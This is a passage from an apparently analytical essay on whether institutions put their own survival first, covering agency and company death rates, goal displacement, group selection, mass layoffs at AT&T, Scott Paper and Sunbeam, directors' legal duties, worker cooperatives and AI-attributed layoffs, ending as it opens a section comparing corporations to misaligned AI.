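Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different result for agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. Of 426 agencies, 251 (59%) no longer existed at the end of 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, also gives 59%, although Lewis's article prints 62%. Yearly rates are a fairer comparison, because many of these agencies were still young in 1997. Kaufman's organisations died at about 0.3% a year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined total of about 6,550 years, so 251 deaths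 come to about 3.8% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

Part of the gap comes from the way Kaufman drew his sample. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 is on neither of his lists. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, and five of them last two years while the other five last fifty. At any given time it has about 10 short-lived agencies and 250 long-lived ones. Somebody who starts from a list of existing agencies will conclude that 96% of agencies last for decades, although half of those the government creates close within two years. Kaufman knew about this problem. According to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, he readily admitted that his selection heavily favoured continuity. (This Kuipers is the political scientist Sanneke Kuipers.)

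Lewis suggests that Kaufman's focus on executive departments may also have made agencies look more durable than they are. This is less convincing, because Boin and colleagues found that agencies from the 1930s lasted about 21 years on average inside cabinet departments and about 32 years outside them.

Lewis's definition of death widens the gap further. He did not count an agency as dead if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger body, but he did if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. For instance, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. The Bureau of Mines ended more completely that year. Congress cut off its funding, and within three months it had closed and more than 1,200 people had lost their jobs.

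A count of agencies whose work stopped would therefore be much lower than Lewis's. This gives the organism view little support, because what survives the agency is a public service with its own beneficiaries. Legislators seem more willing to break up an institution than to end the services it provided, as the dependence view would predict.

Which agencies get closed depends a lot on politics. In Lewis's data, an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when government was divided, since an agency usually has defenders somewhere in a divided government. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts, and Southern conservatives with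 a study of a Mississippi community that touched on race. Eisenhower's secretary of agriculture abolished it after the Republicans won the White House. In Britain, too, ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them.

Animals are also killed by enemies, so these terminations do not refute the organism view. But they suggest that agencies are not very good at defending themselves. Lewis expected bigger agencies to be harder to abolish, but found that those with their own line in the federal budget had no clear advantage.

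Design mattered more. Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action. Lewis estimates that agencies intended to be temporary had more than three times the risk of closing that others had. The group-agent view predicts this higher risk, although the figures do not show whether the temporary agencies closed willingly. A law protects an agency because opponents need a majority in Congress to undo it, and this protection does not require the agency to have a goal of survival.

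Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed peaks about five years after it starts. They also found that agencies are less likely to close when the government's deficit is high, the opposite of what we would expect if politicians closed them mainly to save money.

The party that creates a government organisation sometimes closes it too, so political enemies do not explain every closure. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 New Deal organisations that the federal government created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term to fight the Depression. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Over half had closed within twelve years, before any Republican president or Congress came to power. A Democratic president and Congress, from Roosevelt's own party, abolished 83% of those that closed. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut bureaucracy, did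 not abolish any.

Many of the organisations that closed early seem to have done so because their job was finished. Eight of the 63 organisations gave relief to people in need, and these lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. By the early 1940s war production had given jobs to most of the unemployed. In December 1942 Roosevelt said that the Works Progress Administration, which had employed millions of people, had earned an "honorable discharge", and ordered it to wind down.

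### Companies

Companies listed on a stock exchange disappear even faster than the agencies in Lewis's study. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues examined 26,561 of them, mostly North American, using data from 1950 to 2009. They estimated that half of any group disappears within about ten years, or close to 7% a year.

The estimate measures only a firm's time as a listed company. A firm is "born" when it first reports sales in a commercial database of company accounts, and it "dies" when it stops reporting them. The estimate also depends on the treatment of firms that were still alive in 2009. Leaving them out gives a half-life of only seven years, because doing so tends to exclude long-lived firms. Methods that include them give a half-life of between ten and a half and twelve years.

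The reasons for disappearing matter more here than the rate.

| Reason | Share of disappearances | What usually happens to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Merger or takeover | 45.1% | They receive cash or shares in the buyer |
| Other | 28.0% | Not known |
| No longer listed | 15.2% | Varies |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% | They lose most or all of their money |
| Liquidation | 3.5% | They get whatever is left after the debts |
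| Taken private | 2.8% | The buyer pays them for their shares |

Bankruptcy and liquidation make up only 8% of the total. If none of the unexplained cases were failures, about one listed company in 180 would fail each year. That estimate is surely too low, since some of the companies that left the stock exchange must have been in trouble. But mergers are much more common than known failures, and when a company is sold at a good price, its owners benefit even though the company ends.

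*On the Mortality of Companies* compares the companies in Britain's original FTSE 100 share index of 1984 with those in the 2021 index and finds 53 missing. The longest-lived of these was a brewery that reached 259 years, apparently Scottish & Newcastle, which traced its origins to 1749. In 2008 its board, having turned down several lower offers, agreed to sell it to Carlsberg and Heineken for about £7.8 billion. The board behaved more like a seller holding out for a better price than like a board trying to preserve the company, which would have kept refusing. Company law often expects directors to seek a better price once a sale is certain.

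Many takeovers are less clear than this. Some boards sell because the firm would otherwise collapse, and some managers agree because the buyer has promised them a large payment. The control view can explain sales that enrich the owners as well as sales that enrich the managers, so it needs evidence of who gained. The organism view has more trouble explaining why directors would sell a healthy company, unless its defenders say that the company lives on inside the buyer, in which case they would have to define what counts as a company's death.

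Daepp and colleagues' most surprising result is that a company's risk of disappearing from the stock market hardly changes with age. A company that has been listed for thirty years is about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that has been listed for ten, though the risk is lower in the first few years. They found much the same pattern when they looked at mergers and other exits separately. If listed companies differed greatly and permanently in how well they survive, the fragile ones would disappear first and the risk among the rest would fall. So either these differences are modest, or firms lose their advantages as they get older.

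The pattern cannot hold for every firm, though. At a constant risk of about 10% a year, roughly one company in 22,000 would reach its hundredth year, and even among a hundred million companies, probably none would last two hundred. But several companies in Europe and Japan are older than that. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in 578, lasted until 2006, when it went into liquidation and another company bought its assets. So a few firms probably have some unusual protection, perhaps a loyal family, a valuable site or modest ambitions.

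Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations die, 21 of which met her standards, and found the highest average death rate in the American federal government, with private firms second. She had expected competition to kill companies much faster than politics kills government bodies. Her finding is hard to interpret because a reorganised agency and a bankrupt shop both count as "dead" in such studies. It also concerns agencies, while Rongey's claim on the Extropian list was about states, which can abolish many agencies and carry on.

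### When the purpose has gone

Death rates do not show what happens inside a surviving institution. A drug company that stops looking for cures and lives on income from its old patents would look the same in Daepp and colleagues' data as one that still discovers new drugs. A company can change in this way through what sociologists call *goal displacement*, in which keeping the organisation going replaces its original purpose.

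The American sociologist Robert Merton used the phrase somewhat differently in "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), for what happens when officials learn to follow rules so faithfully that the rules become their purpose. An office needs people to apply its rules reliably, so it trains and promotes them for doing so, and they keep applying the rules even where they no longer make sense. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the pilot on the first flight over the South Pole, who applied for American citizenship. Officials ruled that he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, because he had been in Antarctica with an American expedition. The ruling benefited nobody and did nothing to protect the immigration service, which shows that an office can become useless in this way without becoming any better at surviving.

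Philip Selznick, a former student of Merton's, came closer to the modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency that still exists, built dams and sold electricity in a poor part of the South. It had powerful opponents and needed local supporters, so it let the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers, run much of its farm programme. Selznick called this "co-optation", bringing possible opponents into an organisation so that they stop threatening it. In return, the authority's programme favoured those farmers, and the authority came into conflict with other New Deal agencies trying to help poorer ones. It also gave up a plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

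The authority sacrificed some of the people it was meant to help, partly to survive. But the dependence view better explains which people it sacrificed, since poor tenant farmers had little to offer it and the colleges had a lot. Its directors may also have reasoned that a dam with some unfair farm policies was better for the valley than no dam, though outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that motive from concern for the authority alone.

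The best-known case of an organisation that outlived its purpose is the American charity now called the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis (infantile paralysis is an older name for polio). It asked the public to send in ten-cent coins. It paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a trial showed in 1955 to be safe and effective. New American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952, the worst year, to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

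The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers while this was going on, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He found that many of them already thought of it as more than a polio charity. They were proud of how it brought their towns together and thought it could take on another disease. Sills therefore expected the foundation to find a new purpose. In 1958 it announced that it would work on birth defects and arthritis, and it later concentrated on birth defects and premature birth.

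Critics of institutions like this story because the charity achieved its purpose and did not close. But Sills used it to argue against the idea that organisations inevitably come to put self-preservation first. He described a *succession* of goals, in which an organisation that has achieved one aim takes up another. The foundation had thousands of local branches and much experience of raising money. Closing it would have thrown these away, and anyone who wanted to fight birth defects would have had to rebuild them.

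The foundation put its own survival above people's welfare only if its decision hurt someone. Its staff kept their jobs, which is a reason for suspicion. But donors could stop giving if they disliked the new purpose, and children with birth defects stood to gain from it. People already disabled by polio had the strongest complaint, and some of them felt that the foundation had moved on while they still needed help. The change may therefore have been good for children and bad for some of the people the foundation had served earlier, and the charity's survival does not show whether the change was worthwhile.

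Other organisations have closed after succeeding. Freedom to Marry campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States from 2003 and closed in early 2016, after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in June 2015. It could have moved on to another cause, as other gay rights groups did. An international programme against river blindness in West Africa began in 1974 and closed in 2002, after bringing the disease under control in most of the region. An organisation's purpose can even require it to close before it has succeeded, as a director of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reportedly argued in November 2023.

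Few people have heard of the river blindness programme, which is part of the difficulty in judging whether institutions put their own survival first. An organisation that still exists is easier to study because it has a press office, a website and staff who remember its history, while one that has closed leaves mostly papers. Lewis makes a similar point about American agencies from before 1946, which may seem durable because people remember those that still exist and forget others, such as the Grain Futures Administration. Writers also look for organisations that have outlived their purpose because they make a better story.

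A fair test would take all the organisations that had achieved their aims and count how many closed. The eight New Deal relief bodies come fairly close to this, because the emergency they dealt with did end, and their short average life suggests that most of them did not find another purpose. But eight is a small sample, and these bodies depended on Congress for money, whereas a charity with loyal supporters can decide for itself whether to continue.

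### How strong is selection?

How far selection can shape institutions depends on how often whole groups disappear and on what replaces them.

In 1995 the anthropologist Joseph Soltis, with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, used ethnographers' records to try to measure how often clans died out among New Guinea peoples who fought a great deal. According to Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, their main result was that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, about 35% of men died in war.

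These rates sound high, but they would spread a new custom slowly. Suppose 10% of clans have a custom that protects them completely, while the others die out at the median rate and surviving clans of both kinds grow and split to fill the gaps. In each generation, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.167) ≈ 1.2

To go from 10% of clans to 90%, this ratio has to grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. That takes about 24 generations.

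| Clans dying out per generation | Generations to go from 10% to 90% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 272 | 6,800 |
| 16.7% | 24 | 600 |
| 31.3% | 12 | 290 |

Real customs do not give complete protection, so they would spread more slowly than this. Soltis and his co-authors estimated that a single trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years or so to spread. They concluded that selection between groups was too slow to justify the common habit of explaining every feature of a culture by its benefit to the group.

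Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain that when a clan died out, most of its members survived by joining other groups. They brought their genes with them, so this process could hardly select for genes that help the group. It could select for customs if the refugees adopted those of their new neighbours, but the New Guinea records had little information about the winning clans' customs. Richerson and colleagues find better evidence among the Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. Nuer marriage payments helped hold together larger tribes, which could put more fighters into a dispute, and the Nuer expanded quickly at the expense of the Dinka in the nineteenth century. This account does not show that individual Nuer lived better as a result.

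Turchin adds that most of the fighting in New Guinea was between clans of the same people, who had much the same culture. Whole peoples seldom disappeared, which is why the island still has over a thousand languages. Even very destructive competition can select for almost nothing when the winners resemble the losers.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how fast selection could work among the companies Daepp and colleagues studied. If a habit protected firms completely and firms without it disappeared at 7% a year, the share of firms with the habit would rise from 10% to 90% in a little over sixty years. But most exits with a known cause are mergers, and a firm may attract a buyer because it is doing well. If only bankruptcies and liquidations are counted, the same rise would take about 800 years. If all the unexplained exits were failures too, it would take about 125. Listed companies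 have not existed in large numbers for long enough for selection at the slowest of these rates to have shaped them much.

For agencies, the difficulty is that the threats to their survival change with who holds power. Lewis notes that the agencies Bill Clinton tried to close or merge in 1993 were different from those that congressional Republicans attacked two years later. If each new majority closes the agencies its opponents favour, habits that protect an agency under one majority may endanger it under the next, and no single type of agency becomes more common over time.

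Customs can also spread without any group dying. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains that some of what researchers call group selection consists of people copying a successful group or moving to one. War favours customs that help a group win, whether or not they benefit its members. But an organisation that grows because people choose to join it has to offer them something, so this kind of selection rewards institutions for serving the people they need, at least until those people find it hard to leave.

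Copying may also make selection less clear-cut. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many others and from their own experience, so a custom seldom has a clear parent. Managers similarly bring methods from several employers, so when a firm does well, it is hard to say whose methods selection has favoured.

If competition between groups favours cooperation, people in more competitive industries should trust others more. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) found that trust was higher among workers whose firms faced more competition. Trust also rose among people who moved to more competitive industries, and in American states where competition increased. These increases partly answer the objection that trusting people simply choose competitive work.

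The researchers also ran an experiment in which members of a group could put money into a common pool that benefited all of them. In the usual version, people give less as the rounds go by. In the competitive version, members got their share only if their group did well enough against another. This made giving riskier, but people gave more, kept doing so in later rounds, and afterwards said they trusted people in general more.

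Players in the laboratory experiment by Francois and colleagues changed their own behaviour within a single session. That is far too quick for cooperative groups to have outlived the others, although Francois and colleagues treat their findings as support for cultural group selection. Most players seem to have realised that they needed one another to win. A firm in a competitive market may get more cooperation from its staff for the same reason, but it can still dismiss them once the threat from competitors has passed.

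## Whose interests do mass layoffs serve?

Layoffs are harder to interpret than closures, because a firm that cuts staff may be trying to survive, to enrich its owners, or both. According to the 1990s argument, a company that lays off thousands of people to raise its share price must be acting in its own interest. The argument seemed plausible partly because newspapers repeatedly reported layoffs and rising share prices on the same day.

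### AT&T

On 2 January 1996 the American telephone company AT&T announced that it would split into three companies and cut about 40,000 of its roughly 300,000 jobs. It expected to force out about 30,000 people. In the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Split Into 3 Firms to Cost 40,000 Jobs* (1996), the chairman, Robert Allen, called the cuts necessary for long-term competitiveness, and the president of the main union accused executives of trying to "manipulate their stock prices". The shares rose $2.625 that day to $67.375. The Roanoke Times' *AT&T Cuts 40,000 Jobs* (1996) put the gain in market value at more than $4 billion.

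AT&T had earned $4.7 billion in 1994, so it was not struggling to survive. Allen had some reason to worry about the future, because Congress was about to let local telephone companies compete with AT&T for long-distance calls. But a company that put its own survival first would be unlikely to break itself into three. A defender of the organism view might call the split a kind of reproduction. Shareholders would have had a simpler reason to like it, because AT&T's market value had risen by about $16 billion since the company announced the plan in September.

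The case also fits the dependence view. AT&T's network already handled about 190 million calls a day automatically. An analyst told the Roanoke Times that a strike would have an "almost undetectable effect" on telephone networks and their customers, so the staff had little bargaining power.

Allen may also have gained. Usborne (1996), in *$16m for AT&T boss as 40,000 jobs are cut*, reported that Allen's pay for 1995 was just over $16 million, up from $6.7 million the year before. About two thirds of it was options to buy 750,000 AT&T shares from 1999 at their early 1996 price, so each dollar the shares gained by then would be worth $750,000 to him. Many people inside the company blamed the cuts on earlier management mistakes, especially the disastrous purchase of the computer maker NCR.

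The cuts turned out smaller than the headlines had suggested. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reduces Estimate of Job Cuts, Layoffs* (1996) reported that in March AT&T lowered its estimate of forced layoffs to 18,000, partly because more people had accepted buyouts. By then the shares had fallen to $61.375, below their price before the January announcement. Investors had paid more for the shares because they expected a smaller payroll, but by November 1997 the part of the business that kept the AT&T name had about 5,000 more workers than when it announced the cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Firings May Mark Wide Downsizing*.

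### Scott Paper and Sunbeam

When Albert Dunlap, known in the press as "Chainsaw Al", took over Scott Paper in April 1994, the company had more than $2 billion of debt and had lost almost $300 million the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Corporate Blitzkrieg Brings a Rapid Turnaround*. He dismissed 71% of the headquarters staff. By June 1995 he had cut 11,200 jobs, more than a third of the total, to save $420 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Kimberly-Clark Seeks to Buy Scott Paper in $7-Billion Deal* (1995) quoted him as saying that everything except your family and your dog "is up for sale at the right price".

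Scott's share price roughly quadrupled in less than two years under Dunlap, who sold the company to its rival Kimberly-Clark for $9.4 billion and made about $100 million for himself, according to CNNfn's *Dunlap shakes up Sunbeam* (1996). In December 1995 Scott became a wholly owned subsidiary of Kimberly-Clark, whose chairman announced plans to cut the combined workforce from 60,000 to 52,000.

The dismissed workers lost and the shareholders gained a great deal, but Scott did not survive as a separate company. Its decision to sell itself is a problem for the view that a firm acts for itself when it does not act for its workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Scott Paper to Cut Another 25% of Its Jobs* reported that Scott had already planned 8,300 cuts before Dunlap arrived, so his character only partly explains the job losses.

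In July 1996 Dunlap moved to Sunbeam, which made household appliances. Investors expected him to repeat what he had done at Scott. By late August, before he had announced any large cuts, Sunbeam's shares had risen 73%. He then cut about half of the 12,000 staff, and in March 1998 the shares reached more than $50.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, later alleged that much of the recovery was false. According to the SEC (2001), at least $60 million of the $189 million profit that Sunbeam reported for 1997 came from accounting fraud. One method was to offer customers discounts to take goods early, which moved sales from 1998 into 1997. The SEC also said that Dunlap and his finance chief could have made tens of millions of dollars if they had sold the company at the inflated price.

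No sale took place. Sunbeam instead bought three other companies, which left it with $1.7 billion of debt. The board dismissed Dunlap in June 1998, and by August the share price had fallen to $5.125. Dunlap denied the accusations and later settled without admitting them, paying a $500,000 penalty and $15 million towards a shareholders' lawsuit. The SEC's *Albert Dunlap et al* reports that the settlement also permanently banned him from running a public company. He had not sold any of his Sunbeam shares.

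When Sunbeam filed for bankruptcy in February 2001, its shares had last traded at 51 cents, according to CNNfn's *Sunbeam files Chapter 11* (2001). The reorganisation plan, reproduced in Bank of America's *Schedule 13D*, cancelled the old shares without payment in December 2002 and gave 98.5% of the new ones to Sunbeam's banks. The old shareholders recovered some money through lawsuits, including $110 million from the company's auditor. The business kept making appliances under the name American Household. It therefore survived even though its owners lost their shares, whereas Scott enriched its owners but was absorbed by another firm.

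### How share prices usually react

AT&T's shares might have risen on 2 January anyway, because the whole market rose. Economists deal with this by doing an event study. They estimate how much a share would normally have moved, given what the market did, and subtract that from how much it actually moved. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

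Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period.

AT&T's shares rose from $64.75 to $67.375, or 4.05%. The Standard & Poor's 500 index rose 0.78% that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Markets Start '96 With Bang as Dow Soars 60* (1996). If AT&T's α was 0 and its β was 1, its abnormal return was:

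4.05% − (0 + 1 × 0.78%) = 3.27%

Across AT&T's 1.59 billion shares, that comes to about $3.4 billion. The calculation may understate the effect, because analysts thought AT&T's news was one reason the market rose. AT&T had also said in September that large cuts were likely, so the share price may already have reflected part of the effect.

Large single-day gains like this were not typical. In *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, Farber and Hallock (2008) gathered 4,273 announcements of job cuts by large American firms from the Wall Street Journal and added up abnormal returns from the day before each report to the day after.

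| Period | Average abnormal return over three days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | −0.594% | 0.113 |
| 1980s | −0.240% | 0.118 |
| 1990s | −0.059% | 0.152 |
| All years | −0.315% | 0.073 |

Share prices fell slightly on average and hardly moved in the 1990s. Given the standard error, the true average for the 1990s could have been a little above zero, but there is no sign that investors generally rewarded companies for dismissing people.

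Other studies have mostly found that share prices fall when firms announce layoffs. Dan Worrell, Wallace Davidson and Varinder Sharma (1991) studied 194 announcements from 1979 to 1987 and found that shares fell on average, especially when the layoffs were large or the firm was in financial trouble. *Have Employment Reductions Become Good News for Shareholders?* (Farber and Hallock, 1999) reviews earlier estimates of the price change, which range from −0.05% to −1.29%. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Nicolas Couderc (2006) also found an average fall in their meta-analysis of about forty studies from several countries.

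Although the average share-price response to layoff announcements is near zero, many firms' shares rise. In later American data, shares rose at 40% to 50% of companies that announced unexpected layoffs, so newspapers could accurately report a new example every few weeks.

The small average fall does not show that layoffs harm shareholders, though, because investors often learn from the same announcement that the firm is selling less than they thought. Suppose investors value a firm at $100 million. They then learn that demand has dropped, which would lower that value by $5 million, but that layoffs will save $3 million of the loss. The share price falls 2%, although shareholders are better off than if the firm had kept everyone. To isolate the effect of the layoffs, researchers would need to know what the firm would have been worth with the same weak sales and all its staff.

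Farber and Hallock found that shares fell more when a firm blamed layoffs on weak demand than when it gave another reason. Over the three decades, firms increasingly cited restructuring and costs, but this shift accounted for almost none of the change in the average share-price reaction, which became less negative.

Event studies can also mistake the effect of one piece of news for that of another. AT&T's layoff announcement, for instance, also included office closures and a $6 billion charge against profits. McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, warned that poor research design was leading to false conclusions, and tried to replicate three recent studies to show the problem.

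*Financial consequences of employment-change decisions in major US corporations* (Cascio, Young and Morris, 1997) followed companies for longer, examining 5,479 changes in employment at large firms between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut jobs did no better than the average firm in their industry, while those that also restructured their assets did better. It is therefore hard to argue that dismissals alone reliably helped shareholders. Some managers may have believed they did, or copied other firms that seemed to be doing well.

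Managers might also have cut jobs to raise their own pay, but Kevin Hallock (1998) found no link between layoffs and chief executives' pay once he took account of firm size and other differences between firms. Chief executives of firms that had announced layoffs did earn more and get larger pay rises than others, but bigger firms pay their executives more and also announce more layoffs. Allen's package was badly timed, but it is not evidence that boards in general pay executives for dismissing people.

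### What dismissed workers lose

The harm to workers is much easier to establish. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied people in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then lost their jobs when it shrank sharply in the early 1980s. About six years later, they were still earning around 25% less than if they had kept their jobs, judging by the earnings of similar workers who had. Much of what they had been paid for, such as knowledge of one particular plant, was worth little to other employers.

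Pennsylvania's steel towns did very badly that decade, but later studies found lasting losses elsewhere too. Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury (2020) studied long-serving workers in Washington State who lost their jobs during the recession of 2008 and found that their earnings were about 16% lower after five years. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) estimated that American men who lose their jobs in a mass layoff forgo the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment is low, and 2.8 years' if it is high. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving men in Pennsylvania were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs.

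A typical manager at AT&T earned $55,000, so losing 1.4 years' earnings would have meant losing $77,000, before about $30,000 in severance pay. If all 30,000 people whom the company expected to force out had lost $77,000, their losses would have totaled about $2.3 billion before severance, compared with the $3.4 billion that shareholders gained from the rise in AT&T's shares. This is a rough estimate, because not all of those people were managers and AT&T eventually forced out fewer of them. But shareholders could gain from the cuts while bearing only the severance pay, so they had no financial reason to weigh the rest of the workers' loss against their own gain.

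### What the law requires of directors

Executives sometimes say that the law obliges them to put shareholders first, and the case usually cited for this is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends and use the money to expand his factories, lower the price of his cars and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and were starting to compete with it, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered Ford to pay a large dividend. But it let him go ahead with the new factory, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

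The law still works roughly that way. Under the business judgment rule, Kuipers explains, courts presume that directors acted in the company's best interests, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Directors may therefore keep staff through a bad year, pay them well or spend money on a town if they can say that this will benefit shareholders in the long run, and they rarely have to prove that it will. So the law did not force AT&T to dismiss anyone.

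Directors have less freedom when they openly reject shareholders' interests or sell the company. The men who controlled the website Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence to protect its culture of putting service to users ahead of making money. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck the defence down because directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders. The *Revlon* duty to get the best price applies only once a sale is certain. Before then, a 1985 ruling allows a board facing a hostile bid to consider employees, customers and the community as well.

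These rulings count against Kuipers's claim that increasing shareholder value means increasing the company's own assets, and with them its power. If shareholder value were the same as the firm's own interest, the courts would have had no reason to require directors to sell to a buyer who would dissolve the firm. Dunlap also sold more than $2 billion of Scott's assets while its shares were rising, and Sunbeam's purchase of three companies added assets but helped to ruin its shareholders.

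On the group-agent view, company law gives the firm a goal by design. That fits *Revlon* fairly well, since the goal applies whatever the directors want for themselves. But when a firm is not up for sale, the business judgment rule makes the goal so loose that two boards could respond to the same fall in demand in opposite ways and both obey the law. Their choice then depends heavily on who elects them, and in most American companies only shareholders elect directors.

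### When workers own the firm

Comparing firms with different kinds of owners is a better way to test whose interests layoffs serve than studying more layoffs. If companies dismiss people to protect themselves, they should do so whoever owns them, but if they do it for their owners' benefit, worker-owned firms should behave differently in bad times.

Suppose a sawmill employs 100 workers at $40,000 a year each and loses so much business that it has to save $400,000 a year. Outside owners can dismiss ten people, who each lose their full pay until they find other work. Worker-owners can instead cut everyone's pay by $4,000. They will probably prefer this if they do not know who would be dismissed, or if they expect to need their coworkers' support in a later vote. Worker ownership does not guarantee that losses will be shared, however, because a majority could still vote to dismiss the ten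 newest members.

Ben Craig and John Pencavel (1992) compared worker-owned cooperatives with conventional plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest. When plywood prices fell, the conventional mills mainly cut jobs, while the cooperatives mainly cut earnings. The mills made the same product in the same region, so ownership is a likely cause of the difference.

The pattern also holds in Italy and Uruguay. Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi (2006) found that Italian cooperatives paid about 14% less than conventional firms, and their pay varied more, but their employment was steadier. Gabriel Burdín and Andrés Dean (2009) found that Uruguayan cooperatives adjusted employment less than conventional firms during a period that included the severe crisis of 2002.

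People who value job security may be more likely to join cooperatives, whose members accept lower and less predictable wages in exchange for it. A conventional firm may also find pay cuts harder to arrange. Its staff have reason to suspect that the owners are exaggerating the trouble, whereas members of a cooperative can look at the accounts. So the comparison does not prove that outside owners are indifferent to their staff, but it shows that firms can respond to falling demand without mass dismissals, and that they do so more often when the people who might lose their jobs are in charge.

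Survival does not explain the difference well. Burdín (2014) found that Uruguayan cooperatives had about a 29% lower risk of closing than comparable conventional firms. If conventional firms put survival first, more of them would presumably try to operate as cooperatives do.

Cooperatives are more generous to their members than to their other workers. When Fagor, a Spanish appliance maker in the Mondragon group of cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013, the group found other posts or early retirement for most of Fagor's members. Employees of Fagor's foreign subsidiaries did much the same work but were not members, so they had no claim to this help.

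Giving workers a few board seats has a much weaker effect than giving them ownership. German law used to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of many companies. In August 1994 a reform removed this requirement for newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most older ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared firms that incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change. Firms with worker directors invested more in buildings and machinery and outsourced less work, but they did not pay noticeably higher wages, and their profits were not clearly different.

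These results contradict the fear that worker directors would scare off investment. Such directors do not transform a company, probably because shareholders' representatives can outvote them two to one. The control view predicts this, because worker directors have a voice on the board but do not control it. They may still have changed some decisions by giving managers better information or by showing staff that the managers' figures were honest.

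### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

*Systemic Shock* blamed computers for most of the permanent job losses of the 1990s, and companies now make a similar claim about AI. According to the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of them, or less than 5%.

Firms' statements that AI caused their layoffs are poor evidence of what AI can do, because firms have reason to prefer that explanation. Investors usually react worse to layoffs that a firm blames on weak demand, so an executive who has hired too many people may find it convenient to blame new technology. In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 office job cuts in a message to staff that stressed how much AI was changing business. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were not really about AI, at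 least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture.

In February 2026 Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, reducing its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, said that the business was strong and that a much smaller team could do more with AI tools. Block's shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading.

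By Dorsey's account, Block did not cut the jobs to survive. As a large shareholder, he stood to gain from the rise in its share price, which fits the control view. The cuts also fit the dependence view, which predicts that a firm will keep fewer people when it thinks it needs fewer. But Block published strong quarterly results and a better forecast on the same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the layoffs. Its staff had also roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, which suggests that it might have cut many jobs even without AI. Investors do not always approve of layoffs, either. Pinterest's shares fell when it said in January 2026 that it would dismiss up to 15% of its staff, partly to move money into AI.

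Some firms have already changed their minds about replacing staff with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 its chief executive admitted that service quality had suffered, and it began hiring people again. That year the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The union objected that calls were increasing and took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had misjudged how many people it needed, and offered the 45 workers their jobs back.

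## Are corporations a precedent for AI that is hard to control?

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank used AI as a tool, and found that it did less than they had hoped. Some writers see a closer connection, and regard the company itself as an early form of AI. They draw three quite different conclusions from the comparison:

- Corporations are already *misaligned* artificial agents, which means that people created them but they do not do what the people they are meant to serve want.
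- People can manage AI in much the same way as they have managed corporations.
- Corporations are the real danger, and worrying about AI distracts people from it.

One can accept one of these and reject the others. For instance, if corporations are a weak, slow kind of misaligned AI, that seems a reason to worry more about a stronger, faster kind.

### Companies as slow AI

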